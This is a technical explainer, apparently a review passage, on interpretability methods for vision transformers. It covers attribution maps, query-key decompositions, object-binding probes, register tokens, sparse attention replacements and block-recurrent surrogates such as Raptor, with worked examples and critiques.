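A map of the activations highlights the floor, but 3 of the 5 units there came from the pills (0.5 · 6) and the other 2 came from the face (0.4 · 5).

The floor supplies none of the content, but it still affects the result because its own query helped to set the attention weights. If someone replaced the floor with grass and the three weights became equal, the activation would fall to 11/3, or about 3.7.

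Han and colleagues found a feature much like this in CLIP. It fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, but it activates most strongly on a patch of background floor. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), estimates how much each input patch contributed to a feature's activation at one token. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

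### Testing the map by inserting patches

To test these maps, Han and colleagues start with a blank image, insert the original patches in order of estimated importance, and record how quickly the feature's activation recovers. The score is the area under the curve of activation against patches inserted.

In the toy example, with the attention weights held fixed, ranking the patches by activation gives the order floor, face, pills. The activation at the floor token starts at 0 and goes to 0, 2 and then 5, which gives an area of 30% of the maximum. Ranking them by contribution gives the order pills, face, floor. The activation again starts at 0 but goes to 3, 5 and then 5, which gives an area of 70%.

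Han and colleagues ran this test on CLIP ViT-L/14, with a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, trained on 500 million patches from ImageNet. They estimated the contributions in four ways: plain gradients, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP (which hides random combinations of patches) and AttnLRP. AttnLRP did best. Across the layers, the CaFE maps recovered activations much faster than the activation ranking. The maps gave a modest improvement even for features that fire in the expected place.

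The activation ranking is an easy baseline to beat, since it wasn't designed to identify causes. A blank image with a few patches is also unlike CLIP's training images. A map can't show whether the feature depends on both the pills and the face or only one of them, since it assigns some attribution to both in either case.

### How AttnLRP divides the credit

AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers first designed to score single pixels in image classifiers, according to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). LRP treats the output as a fixed amount of "relevance" and passes it backwards. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, so the scores at every layer should add up to the output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this a conservation principle. In a linear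 layer, each input can receive relevance in proportion to what it added. In the toy example, this gives 3 to the pills and 2 to the face.

An activation function passes its relevance to its input unchanged. For GELU, this amounts to holding the gate constant, as Mehri and colleagues do in LibraGrad.

Achtibat and colleagues (2024) extended LRP to attention and normalisation layers in AttnLRP. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a closely related form that takes only one backward pass:

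$$R(x) = x\odot\tilde\nabla_x z$$

Here $z$ is the output to be explained, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\tilde\nabla$ is a gradient computed with modified rules at the non-linear steps.

Attention needs its own rule because it multiplies weights by content, and both depend on the image. Ordinary gradients can count this product twice. Giving half of the relevance to each factor restores the total. In the example, 2.5 units would go to the content of the pills and face, and the other 2.5 would go to the attention weights and from there to the tokens that produced them. The floor could then receive relevance for influencing where the attention head attends.

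### How common non-local features are

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 SAE features in each layer by hand and counted those that fired in a different place from their effective receptive field. Before layer 9, the few they found were all features of the [CLS] token, which has no position in the image. The share then rose sharply, peaking at about 14% in layer 22, where examples include "knight in armour" and "three".

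With only 100 features per layer, the true rate behind a measured 14% could easily be 8% or 20%. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative. They come from Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so the earliest features tend to be the most general.

Even so, the result matters for circuits whose features are labeled from the patches where they fire. A few labels in the late layers are probably wrong, while those in the early layers are less likely to be. Checking a circuit with three features in each of 11 layers with CaFE would take 33 backward passes for one image. This would also connect every feature to the pixels, which the residual replacement model doesn't do even for its first layer. But CaFE skips the features in between, so it shows where the evidence is but not how the network processes it.

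### Why a head attends to a patch

Attention weights come from scores, and each score is the dot product of one token's query and another token's key. If a few features describe each token, the score splits into one term for every pair of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, write it as

$$q^\top k = z_q^\top G\,z_k$$

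where $z_q$ and $z_k$ hold the feature activations of the two tokens, and $G$ is a matrix that contains the strength of each pairing. This form is called bilinear because the score is linear in either token's features when the other's stay fixed.

Suppose the query comes from a patch with "wheel" at 2 and "red" at 1. One candidate patch is a car door, with "door" at 3 and "red" at 1. The other is a brick wall, with "red" at 3.

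| Query feature and key feature | Strength in $G$ | Car door | Brick wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel, door | 0.5 | 2 · 3 · 0.5 = 3 | 0 |
| wheel, red | 0.1 | 2 · 1 · 0.1 = 0.2 | 2 · 3 · 0.1 = 0.6 |
| red, door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red, red | 1 | 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 | 1 · 3 · 1 = 3 |
| Total | | 4.2 | 3.6 |

With only these two candidates and without the usual scaling, the softmax gives the door 65% of the attention. Without "wheel" in the query, the scores become 1 and 3, and the door gets only 12%. So "wheel" determines what this head retrieves, but any graph that holds the attention weights fixed will miss this effect.

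Writing out every term for an image would be impractical. With 128 active features per token, each pair of tokens has 16,384 terms per head, so ViT-B/16 would have about 92 billion across its 144 heads.

### Content and position

Singular value decomposition gives a much shorter list. It rewrites a head's combined query and key weights as a sum of modes, each pairing one query direction $u_i$ with one key direction $v_i$ at a strength $\sigma_i$. The score between tokens $x$ and $y$ is then

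$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(x\cdot u_i)(y\cdot v_i)$$

A head in ViT-B/16 has 64 dimensions, so it has at most 64 modes. Pan and colleagues applied this decomposition to vision transformers in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024). In Lee and colleagues' summary, that paper and later work found channels that communicate either positional or content information.

The later work, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), first separates position from content in each token. Suppose a top-left patch token is (3, 1), the average top-left token over many images is (2, 0), and the average over all positions is (1, 0). The token then splits into a general part (1, 0), a positional part (1, 0) and a content part (1, 1). The paper applies this split to 5,000 ImageNet images in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2, and measures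 how strongly each part contributes to each mode.

In both models, most of the interaction was between content and content, followed by content and position. Some heads mainly compared content, some compared positions, and others combined the two. DINOv2 relied more on combinations of content and position than the supervised model did, and spread its computation over more modes. Its middle layers kept the image's two-dimensional layout, whereas the supervised model had collapsed it to nearly one dimension by then. Doshi and colleagues connect this with DINOv2's better handling of whole shapes, although two models are too few to establish the link.

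Their linear classifier couldn't recover a patch's position from its content part, but this is weak evidence of separation because subtracting each position's average practically guarantees it. If the top of an image varies more in colour than the bottom, the content part still carries information about position, and a bilinear score might be able to use it. Their measure of interaction strength can also mislead, because a term that raises a query's score equally for every key has no effect after the softmax.

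The modes may not correspond to features. The decomposition forces a head's query directions to be perpendicular to one another, and does the same for its key directions, but a network that stores features in superposition has to use overlapping directions.

### Isolating one feature by contrast

Lee and colleagues start from a feature that someone has already chosen. For each query, they take one key that matches it on the feature and one that doesn't, with everything else the same. They average the product of query and key over many such cases and subtract:

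$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top]$$

As a small example, suppose the first number in each query and key encodes shape and the second encodes colour, both as +1 or −1. The matching key has the query's shape, the other key has the opposite shape, and both have the same random colour. The colour terms average out, so the only non-zero entry of $\Delta C$ is a 2 that pairs shape with shape. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then shows which directions the head uses for the feature and how many it needs.

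The method recovered the right number of directions in toy attention heads, provided the head had enough dimensions to keep the features apart. In the language model Llama 3.1-8B, some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping two items' components in this small subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other, so these heads also use information outside the subspace.

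Lee and colleagues tested only toy models and language models. It would be hard to find two patches in photographs that differ in only one property, for the same reason that it is hard to find a "corrupted" photograph for patching. The easiest property to start with may be whether two patches belong to the same object, because several datasets include outlines of every object.

### Patches of the same object

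A network that finds an ear and a muzzle also needs to know whether they belong to the same dog. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patch tokens come from one object. The best probe used a bilinear score, like attention:

$$\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ project the tokens into a small subspace. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

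| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 |

MAE learns by filling in missing patches, and its low score suggests that binding depends on how a model is trained, not on architecture alone. In a test image with three red cars and a red boat, DINOv2's middle layers separated the individual cars, while its later layers increasingly grouped the cars together.

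The evidence that attention uses this information is thin. In two middle-layer examples, attention weights and probe scores had correlations of 0.163 and 0.201, so one accounts for at most 4% of the variation in the other. Li and colleagues reply that attention has many other functions. They also shuffled the binding part of the tokens among patches at layer 18, which lowered a score for outlining individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2. Shuffling a random component of the same size would be a useful control, because it might lower the score by a similar amount. A more direct test, following Lee and colleagues, would be to swap only the binding part of two keys in one head and see whether attention moves from one object to the other.

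Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, shows that the probes succeed mainly on nearby patches. For two patches of one object at distance $d$, the average probability that the probe gives to "same object" follows

$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

On the COCO dataset, the probability for DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted range $\lambda$ was 5.5 patches and the floor $c$ was 0.43. CLIP gave similar values. The probability fell with all three types of probe, though at different rates.

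The decline is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches look alike, and Singal considers the floor more important. But a floor of 0.43 indicates binding only if the probe gives a clearly lower probability to equally distant patches from different objects. Singal links the floor to class. The probes were 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, about twice the gap that simple feature similarity produced. So the network may represent "both are dog" across the whole image but "both are this dog" only over short distances. Contrasting keys for binding should therefore be matched for both class and distance.

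### Patches that store information about the whole image

Vision transformers can develop a few patch tokens with unusually large vectors (high norms) that hold information unrelated, or nearly so, to their own part of the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet and colleagues added registers, which are extra tokens tied to no patch, to give the network somewhere else to store information. DINOv2 made registers popular.

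*Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (Su, 2026) reviews explanations of where these tokens come from. An and colleagues (2025) link similar outliers in language models to the softmax, where they help scale attention according to context. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) attribute the tokens to training on whole-image labels, which lets a vision transformer use irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the scene. Su considers the large vectors a symptom of a wider problem, in which information about the whole image spreads into patches whose own content gives no reason to store it there.

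Nobody seems to have measured how these tokens affect maps of a path, but they could distort them. Suppose a "dog" feature has an activation of 2 on each of ten patches that show the dog, and 60 on one patch of sky that the network uses for storage. That sky patch accounts for three quarters of the feature's total activation. A graph that averages over tokens would mostly reflect the storage patch, and a heatmap of activations would be brightest on the sky. Kim and colleagues' SAEs rescale each token before encoding it, which should reduce this problem. Attribution back to the pixels should also help, because it can trace the information stored in the sky patch back to the dog.

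Some of CaFE's non-local features may have the same explanation. If so, the tokens where they fire should have unusually high norms, which would be easy to check.

Su tried to reduce the spreading by replacing the softmax with entmax-1.5, which can set attention weights to exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1.6 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07, while entmax-1.5 gives 0.64, 0.36 and 0. In a small DINO model trained from scratch, entmax-1.5 raised a segmentation score from 42.8 to 48.8 without lowering ImageNet accuracy, while four registers raised the score to 44.3. Su trained only one small model per method and didn't examine circuits, but the result suggests that vision transformers can work with sparser attention.

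### Sparse replacements for attention

Sparser attention would leave fewer connections to explain. Researchers have developed two ways to make a trained model's attention sparse for this purpose, but have demonstrated them only on language models.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace an attention block with Lorsa, which does for attention what a transcoder does for an MLP. It has thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For token $i$, the activation of small head $h$ is

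$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h\cdot x_j)$$

where $A_{ij}^h$ is its attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $w_v^h$ is the direction it reads. Only the heads with the largest activations write anything. In the toy image, one small head might carry "pills" to the floor token and another "frown", so that each has a simple description and its sources are visible.

For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues used about 6,000 small heads per layer, with 64 active per token. In an automated test, these heads were about as interpretable as SAE features. About a quarter of them corresponded to work that the original model had spread over several heads. The main weakness is that the small heads share queries and keys in groups of 64, so they aren't fully separate explanations of why the model attends where it does. Most of the small heads also never became active.

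Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every attention weight and continue training the model, penalising open gates for as long as its loss stays close to the original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and the larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task then took 9 heads instead of 61.

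Pythia-160M has the same width and number of heads as ViT-B/16, which allows a rough estimate of the cost for an image with 197 tokens:

| | Original attention | Lorsa, same settings as Pythia-160M | Gates, same sparsity as GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 28 million | 226 million | 28 million |
| Attention weights to inspect | 5.6 million | 45 million | 12,300 |
| Multiplications per image | 6 billion | 39 billion | 6 billion |

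Computation wouldn't be the obstacle to using Lorsa, which would need about twice as many multiplications as all of ViT-B/16. He et al. drew their training data from 800 million tokens, equivalent to about 4 million images, or three passes through ImageNet.

Interpreting the result would be harder. With 64 active heads per token, one image would have about 151,000 active units over the 12 layers. SAEs for images have also needed far more active features than SAEs for text. One would still have to trace back from the prediction to find the few units that matter to it.

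The gates would leave far fewer connections to examine, about 85 per head, or fewer than one for every two tokens. But GPT-2 reached that sparsity on sequences of only 64 tokens, and recognising a texture may require collecting weak evidence from many patches. The gated network would also be a different model, and a similar loss doesn't guarantee that it makes the same mistakes for the same reasons, so its circuits might not explain the original network.

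## Replacing whole blocks with simpler networks

Sparse replacements usually make a network larger, because they swap a few dense parts for thousands of features that a person might be able to interpret. The opposite approach is to look for a smaller network that does the same computation, without labeling its parts. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a trained vision transformer can be rewritten with a few distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row. A block is an entire layer, including its attention and MLP.

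They call this the block-recurrent hypothesis. For every layer $\ell$, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert f_\ell(x) - \big(B_k^{(n_k)}\circ\dots\circ B_1^{(n_1)}\big)(x)\big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ holds the tokens after layer $\ell$, and $B_j^{(n_j)}$ means applying block $j$ $n_j$ times. The repetitions add up to $\ell$, so the rewritten network takes as many steps as the original and has to match it at every layer, not only at the end. The hypothesis sets no value for $\varepsilon$ and says only that $k$ should be much smaller than the number of layers, so it can be more or less true of a given network.

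### Finding the phases

The idea comes from comparing layers. For each pair of layers, Jacobs and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between a token's vectors at the two layers. For many vision transformers, the matrix of these similarities has bright squares along the diagonal. Each square corresponds to a phase, a run of neighbouring layers at which a token's vectors are similar. Convolutional networks can have such squares too. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) links them to one dominant direction of variation that many layers pass along.

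To find the boundaries, Jacobs and colleagues use what they call a max-cut algorithm. It scores a phase from layer $i$ to layer $j$ by its average similarity,

$$g(i,j)=\frac{1}{(j-i+1)^2}\sum_{p=i}^{j}\sum_{q=i}^{j}S_{pq}$$

and picks the $k$ phases with the highest total score. It doesn't need to try every division, because the best way to split the first $j$ layers into $t$ phases always extends a best way to split some shorter run into $t-1$.

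Suppose a network has four layers. The similarity is 0.9 between layers 1 and 2, 0.8 between 3 and 4, 0.5 between 2 and 3, 0.4 between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4, and 0.3 between 1 and 4. The algorithm cuts after layer 2 because that gives the highest total, 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85. Cutting after layer 1 gives 1.71, and cutting after layer 3 gives 1.73. The algorithm returns $k$ phases for any matrix, even one without visible squares. For the base size of DINOv2 and $k=3$, the phases are layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

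Jacobs and colleagues tested whether the phases are meaningful by replacing up to three of DINOv2's layers with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when the copies came from the same phase and collapsed when they came from a different one. This is their most direct evidence about the original network, since it involves no retraining. But layers in the same phase also tend to be closer together, so proximity could also explain the result. Swapping layers 7 and 8, neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary, would separate the two explanations. Skipping a layer entirely would be another useful control, since a copy may do no harm only because the layer it replaces does little.

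### Training in two stages

Jacobs and colleagues call their recurrent surrogate Raptor. Each of its blocks has the architecture of one DINOv2 layer, and they train it to reproduce DINOv2's activations on ImageNet with a mixture of two losses:

$$\mathcal L = \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{TF}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{AR}}$$

In the first loss, teacher forcing, the block receives DINOv2's true activations at one layer and predicts those at the next. In the second, the autoregressive loss, the block receives its own previous prediction, as it will when it runs alone.

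In the first stage, each block trains separately on its own phase for 20 epochs. The weight $\lambda$ falls from 0.5 to 0 over the first five, so the block gradually loses access to the correct inputs. In the second stage, the researchers join the blocks and train the whole chain for another 20 epochs with the autoregressive loss alone. They added the ingredients one at a time to a three-block Raptor:

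| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 3.9% |
| + autoregressive loss | 72.7% |
| + depth scaling | 75.2% |
| + extra weight on the [CLS] token | 76.7% |
| + second stage | 82.4% |
| + fine-tuned classifier | 83.0% |

Teacher forcing alone fails because errors compound, as they did when transcoders replaced several MLPs in a row. Depth scaling gives each block a small extra network that takes the layer's number as input and rescales the block's output, so the block isn't quite the same function at every step. The extra network has about 40,000 weights, compared with 7 million in the block, and it raised accuracy by 2.5 points, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on it.

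### What Raptor preserves

The researchers evaluated Raptor with linear probes, simple read-outs trained on the surrogate's frozen output. Segmentation (labelling every pixel) is scored by mIoU, where higher is better. The last column is the error in estimating distances in metres.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
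| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, base (the original) | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Raptor surrogates with two and three blocks recover 96% and 98% of the original's classification accuracy. On segmentation, they reach only 83% and 91% of the original's score, and even a four-block surrogate does worse than the small DINOv2. Raptor evidently loses more of the information in the patch tokens than of the information used for classification.

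Two networks with similar accuracy can still make different predictions, as happened with CLIP's transcoders. Jacobs and colleagues don't report how often Raptor and DINOv2 disagree, but they do compare the two networks' activations, which is more informative than comparing accuracy. The cosine similarity is mostly above 0.7 across the layers. At 0.7, about half of the squared length of DINOv2's activation vector lies outside the direction of Raptor's. That is a loose match for a hypothesis that requires the intermediate layers to agree.

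### Where the phases come from

One cause seems to be stochastic depth, a training method that randomly skips layers. Jacobs and colleagues trained ViTs on CIFAR-100 with different skipping rates and then fitted a three-block Raptor to each. Higher rates made the ViT's layers more similar, made the ViT easier to imitate, and raised the accuracy of both the ViT and its Raptor. They excluded rates of 0.7 and above, where training went wrong. The result makes sense, because a layer whose predecessor may have been skipped has to handle input from different stages of the computation.

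Raptor reproduced the activations of untrained ViTs better than those of trained ones. An untrained network hasn't learned a program for recognising images, so a close fit alone isn't evidence that training found a simple program. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the phases reflect both the residual architecture and training. When they let a ViT overfit, the reconstruction of its [CLS] token got worse, which supports some role for training.

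### How the tokens move

Jacobs and colleagues also treat the layers as time steps and follow each token's direction through DINOv2-Giant, a larger model. They study directions because the vectors keep getting longer. The angle that a token turns in one layer is

$$s_\ell = \arccos\langle\hat x_{\ell+1},\hat x_\ell\rangle$$

where $\hat x_\ell$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$, rescaled to length 1. Register tokens turn little, patch tokens turn more, and the [CLS] token makes sharp turns late in the network, which fits its role of collecting information for the prediction. In late layers, the patch tokens increasingly move together. Their updates concentrate in about six dimensions, and more and more of them point in a common direction.

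Some of the other findings follow partly from how the researchers measured them. Every token's direction converges on its final direction, but the similarity always reaches 1 at the last layer because that layer is compared with itself. Turning speeds change at the phase boundaries, but the algorithm chose those boundaries based on drops in the same kind of similarity.

The researchers also added a small disturbance at one layer and measured how far the final direction moved. Later disturbances to patch tokens had less effect. If the disturbance has a fixed size, it is a smaller fraction of a longer vector, so growing vectors could produce this pattern even if the network did not correct the disturbance. The result for the [CLS] token is harder to explain this way, because late disturbances moved it more even though its vector also grows.

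None of these measurements uses Raptor. They describe the original network directly, and they would stand even if the block-recurrent hypothesis were wrong.

### Similar tokens without repeated steps

Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) object in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* that the squares in the similarity matrix can appear without recurrence. If each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, neighbouring layers will have similar tokens whatever the additions are.

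Suppose a token starts as a vector of length 10. Layers 1, 2, 4 and 5 each add a vector of length 1, and layer 3 adds one of length 10. Every addition is perpendicular to everything before it. The squared lengths after the five layers are 101, 102, 202, 203 and 204, and the similarity between an earlier layer $a$ and a later layer $b$ is $\lVert x_a\rVert/\lVert x_b\rVert$:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
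|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.707 | 0.705 | 0.704 |
| Layer 2 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Layer 3 | 0.707 | 0.711 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Layer 4 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Layer 5 | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 1 |

The matrix has two clear phases, layers 1–2 and layers 3–5, but no two layers do the same thing, since the similarity between what any two layers add is 0.

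Language models can behave similarly. *Deja Vu* (2023) found that a layer in the OPT models adds a vector that is much shorter than its input and nearly perpendicular to it, so the layer's input and output have a cosine similarity close to 1. Without layer 3's large step, similarity in the example would rise smoothly as two layers get closer, with no sharp boundary. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) reports this smoother pattern in DeiT-S, a small supervised vision transformer.

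But small additions can't fully explain DINOv2. Tomar and colleagues found that in the late layers of the self-supervised models they tested, a layer adds more than the stream already contains. Tokens can still keep their direction if the addition points nearly the same way. If a token is (10, 0) and a layer adds (12, 1), the result is (22, 1), and its cosine similarity to the original token is 0.999. This strengthens the objection by giving a second way to get similar tokens without repeated steps.

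The objection applies to the matrices but not to Raptor. Jacobs and colleagues built Raptor because they accept that similar representations don't imply similar functions. Comparing functions directly would mean giving two layers the same input and comparing what they add. The layer-swapping test comes close to this.

### One layer for each phase

Tomar and colleagues propose a surrogate without the repetition, the Transformer-Within-Transformer (TWT), which replaces each phase with a single layer that maps the phase's input directly to its output. They divide the network into as few phases as possible while keeping the cosine distance between the first and last layer of each below a threshold. For each phase, they test every original layer and the average of them all, and initialize the new layer with whichever best approximates this mapping. They then train all the new layers together to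 match DINOv2's activations at the phase boundaries and at the end of the network.

They compared it with Raptor and with WDPruning, which keeps only the first few layers and retrains them. All three surrogates below have six distinct layers, and the figures are ImageNet accuracies:

| Model | Original | WDPruning | Raptor | TWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 83.1% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
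| DINOv2 | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| DINOv3 | 85.2% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

TWT matches Raptor with half the computation, so the repeated steps don't seem necessary for classification at this size. The phases don't seem very important either, because retraining the first six layers comes within 0.7 points of TWT on all three models.

Repetition matters more when compression is stronger or the task depends on patches. With five layers on DINOv2, Raptor scored 83.4% and TWT 82.4%. On segmentation with six layers, Raptor scored 44.2 and TWT 42.9, compared with 47.3 for the original DINOv2.

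In some tests on microscope images of tissue, TWT did better than the original network. Tomar and colleagues suggest this is because the skipped steps had been accumulating noise. The improvement is useful in a tool for pathologists, but it makes TWT a less faithful copy of the original, as with the SAE that improved DINO.

### Several programs for one network

*TOAST* (2024) replaces groups of layers with a linear map, which needs no training but can't move information between patches according to their content. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) replaces DINOv2's 12 layers with one layer applied 12 times. The resulting network, reViT, can store several MLPs and blend their weights in different proportions at each depth. It learns only from DINOv2's final output, and reaches 79.4% with one stored MLP and 83.9% with eight.

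At most depths, one of reViT's stored MLPs dominates, and each dominates over an unbroken run of steps. Bulat and colleagues point out that the training objective does not require such phases. However, a tiny network sets the MLPs' proportions from depth alone, so they can only change gradually. One would expect this design to produce unbroken runs whether or not DINOv2 has phases.

Raptor takes 12 steps with three sets of weights, TWT takes six steps that never repeat, and reViT takes 12 steps with a changing blend. Researchers trained all three to match DINOv2, and each comes within about 1.5 points of its accuracy, but they can't all be the program DINOv2 runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the proxy fidelity problem, in which a surrogate may contain circuits that the original lacks. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. The success of these surrogates shows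 that a simpler program is possible, but doesn't establish that DINOv2 already uses one.

Testing on unfamiliar images would help choose between them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of small language models matched the originals on familiar data but matched them less closely on new kinds of data. For a vision transformer, one could show both networks graffiti without a freight car, or an apple with a misleading word on it, and check whether they make the same mistakes. One could also remove the same direction from both streams at layer 3 and compare how the later layers change.

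### Is a shorter program an explanation?

Even a surrogate that passed these tests would consist of uninterpreted weights. The blocks of a two-block Raptor have about 14 million weights, compared with 85 million in DINOv2's 12 layers, but a reader learns no more about ears and muzzles from the smaller set of unlabelled numbers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) says that compression always reflects some sensitivity to structure, but that compression alone doesn't determine what has been understood.

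Sharing weights across layers may not reduce the number of labels. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) trained a ViT from scratch with one layer that runs 12 times. It reached 77.9% on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary ViT-B with ten times as many weights, although a narrower version scored ten points below its ordinary counterpart. Attention settled on the object around the middle steps, then drifted off it while accuracy was still rising. The same neuron responded to simple textures in early steps and to more structured patterns in later ones. A neuron like this needs a separate label for each stage, so a full account would have to cover 12 steps despite the single set of weights.

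The best reply is that compressibility limits how complex a full account has to be. Jacobs and colleagues express this with Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If the hypothesis held exactly, then

$$K_{\text{Levin}}(f_\ell)\ \le\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}DL(B_j) + O(k\log\ell) + \log R(f_\ell) + O(1)$$

where $DL(B_j)$ is the number of bits needed to write down block $j$'s weights and $R(f_\ell)$ is the running time of the original. The second term covers the list of how often each block runs. With three blocks, the weights take about a quarter of the space that 12 separate layers would. Including the running time matters, because it rules out a very short program that would take far too long to run.

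This bound is a real constraint, and the transcoders and SAEs described earlier provide nothing comparable. But its proof assumes zero error, which Raptor doesn't achieve, so the bound applies to Raptor, and an exact account of DINOv2 would also have to describe Raptor's errors. The bound also limits only the length of the shortest account. A readable one may be much longer, just as CLIP's cross-layer transcoder is much larger than the MLPs it replaces.

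Some evidence suggests that understanding and short descriptions go together. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves that 151 small transformers reach a certain accuracy. Proofs that used more knowledge of the mechanism tended to be shorter, and the parts that were hard to shorten seemed to correspond to components that nobody understood. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) found that choosing the sparse autoencoders that give the shortest description produced more intuitive features in several examples. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that shortening an explanation while keeping it faithful gives researchers a measurable goal. In all three papers, the descriptions being shortened divide the network into parts that people can interpret, whereas Raptor's parts are whole layers.

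Raptor could still make such parts easier to find. All the steps in a phase that uses one block could share one transcoder, so "yellow" would be the same feature at every step rather than a chain of near-duplicates. Researchers would also need to examine the weights connecting the transcoder's features only once per phase. Before using those connections to explain DINOv2, they would need to ablate the matching directions in DINOv2 itself.
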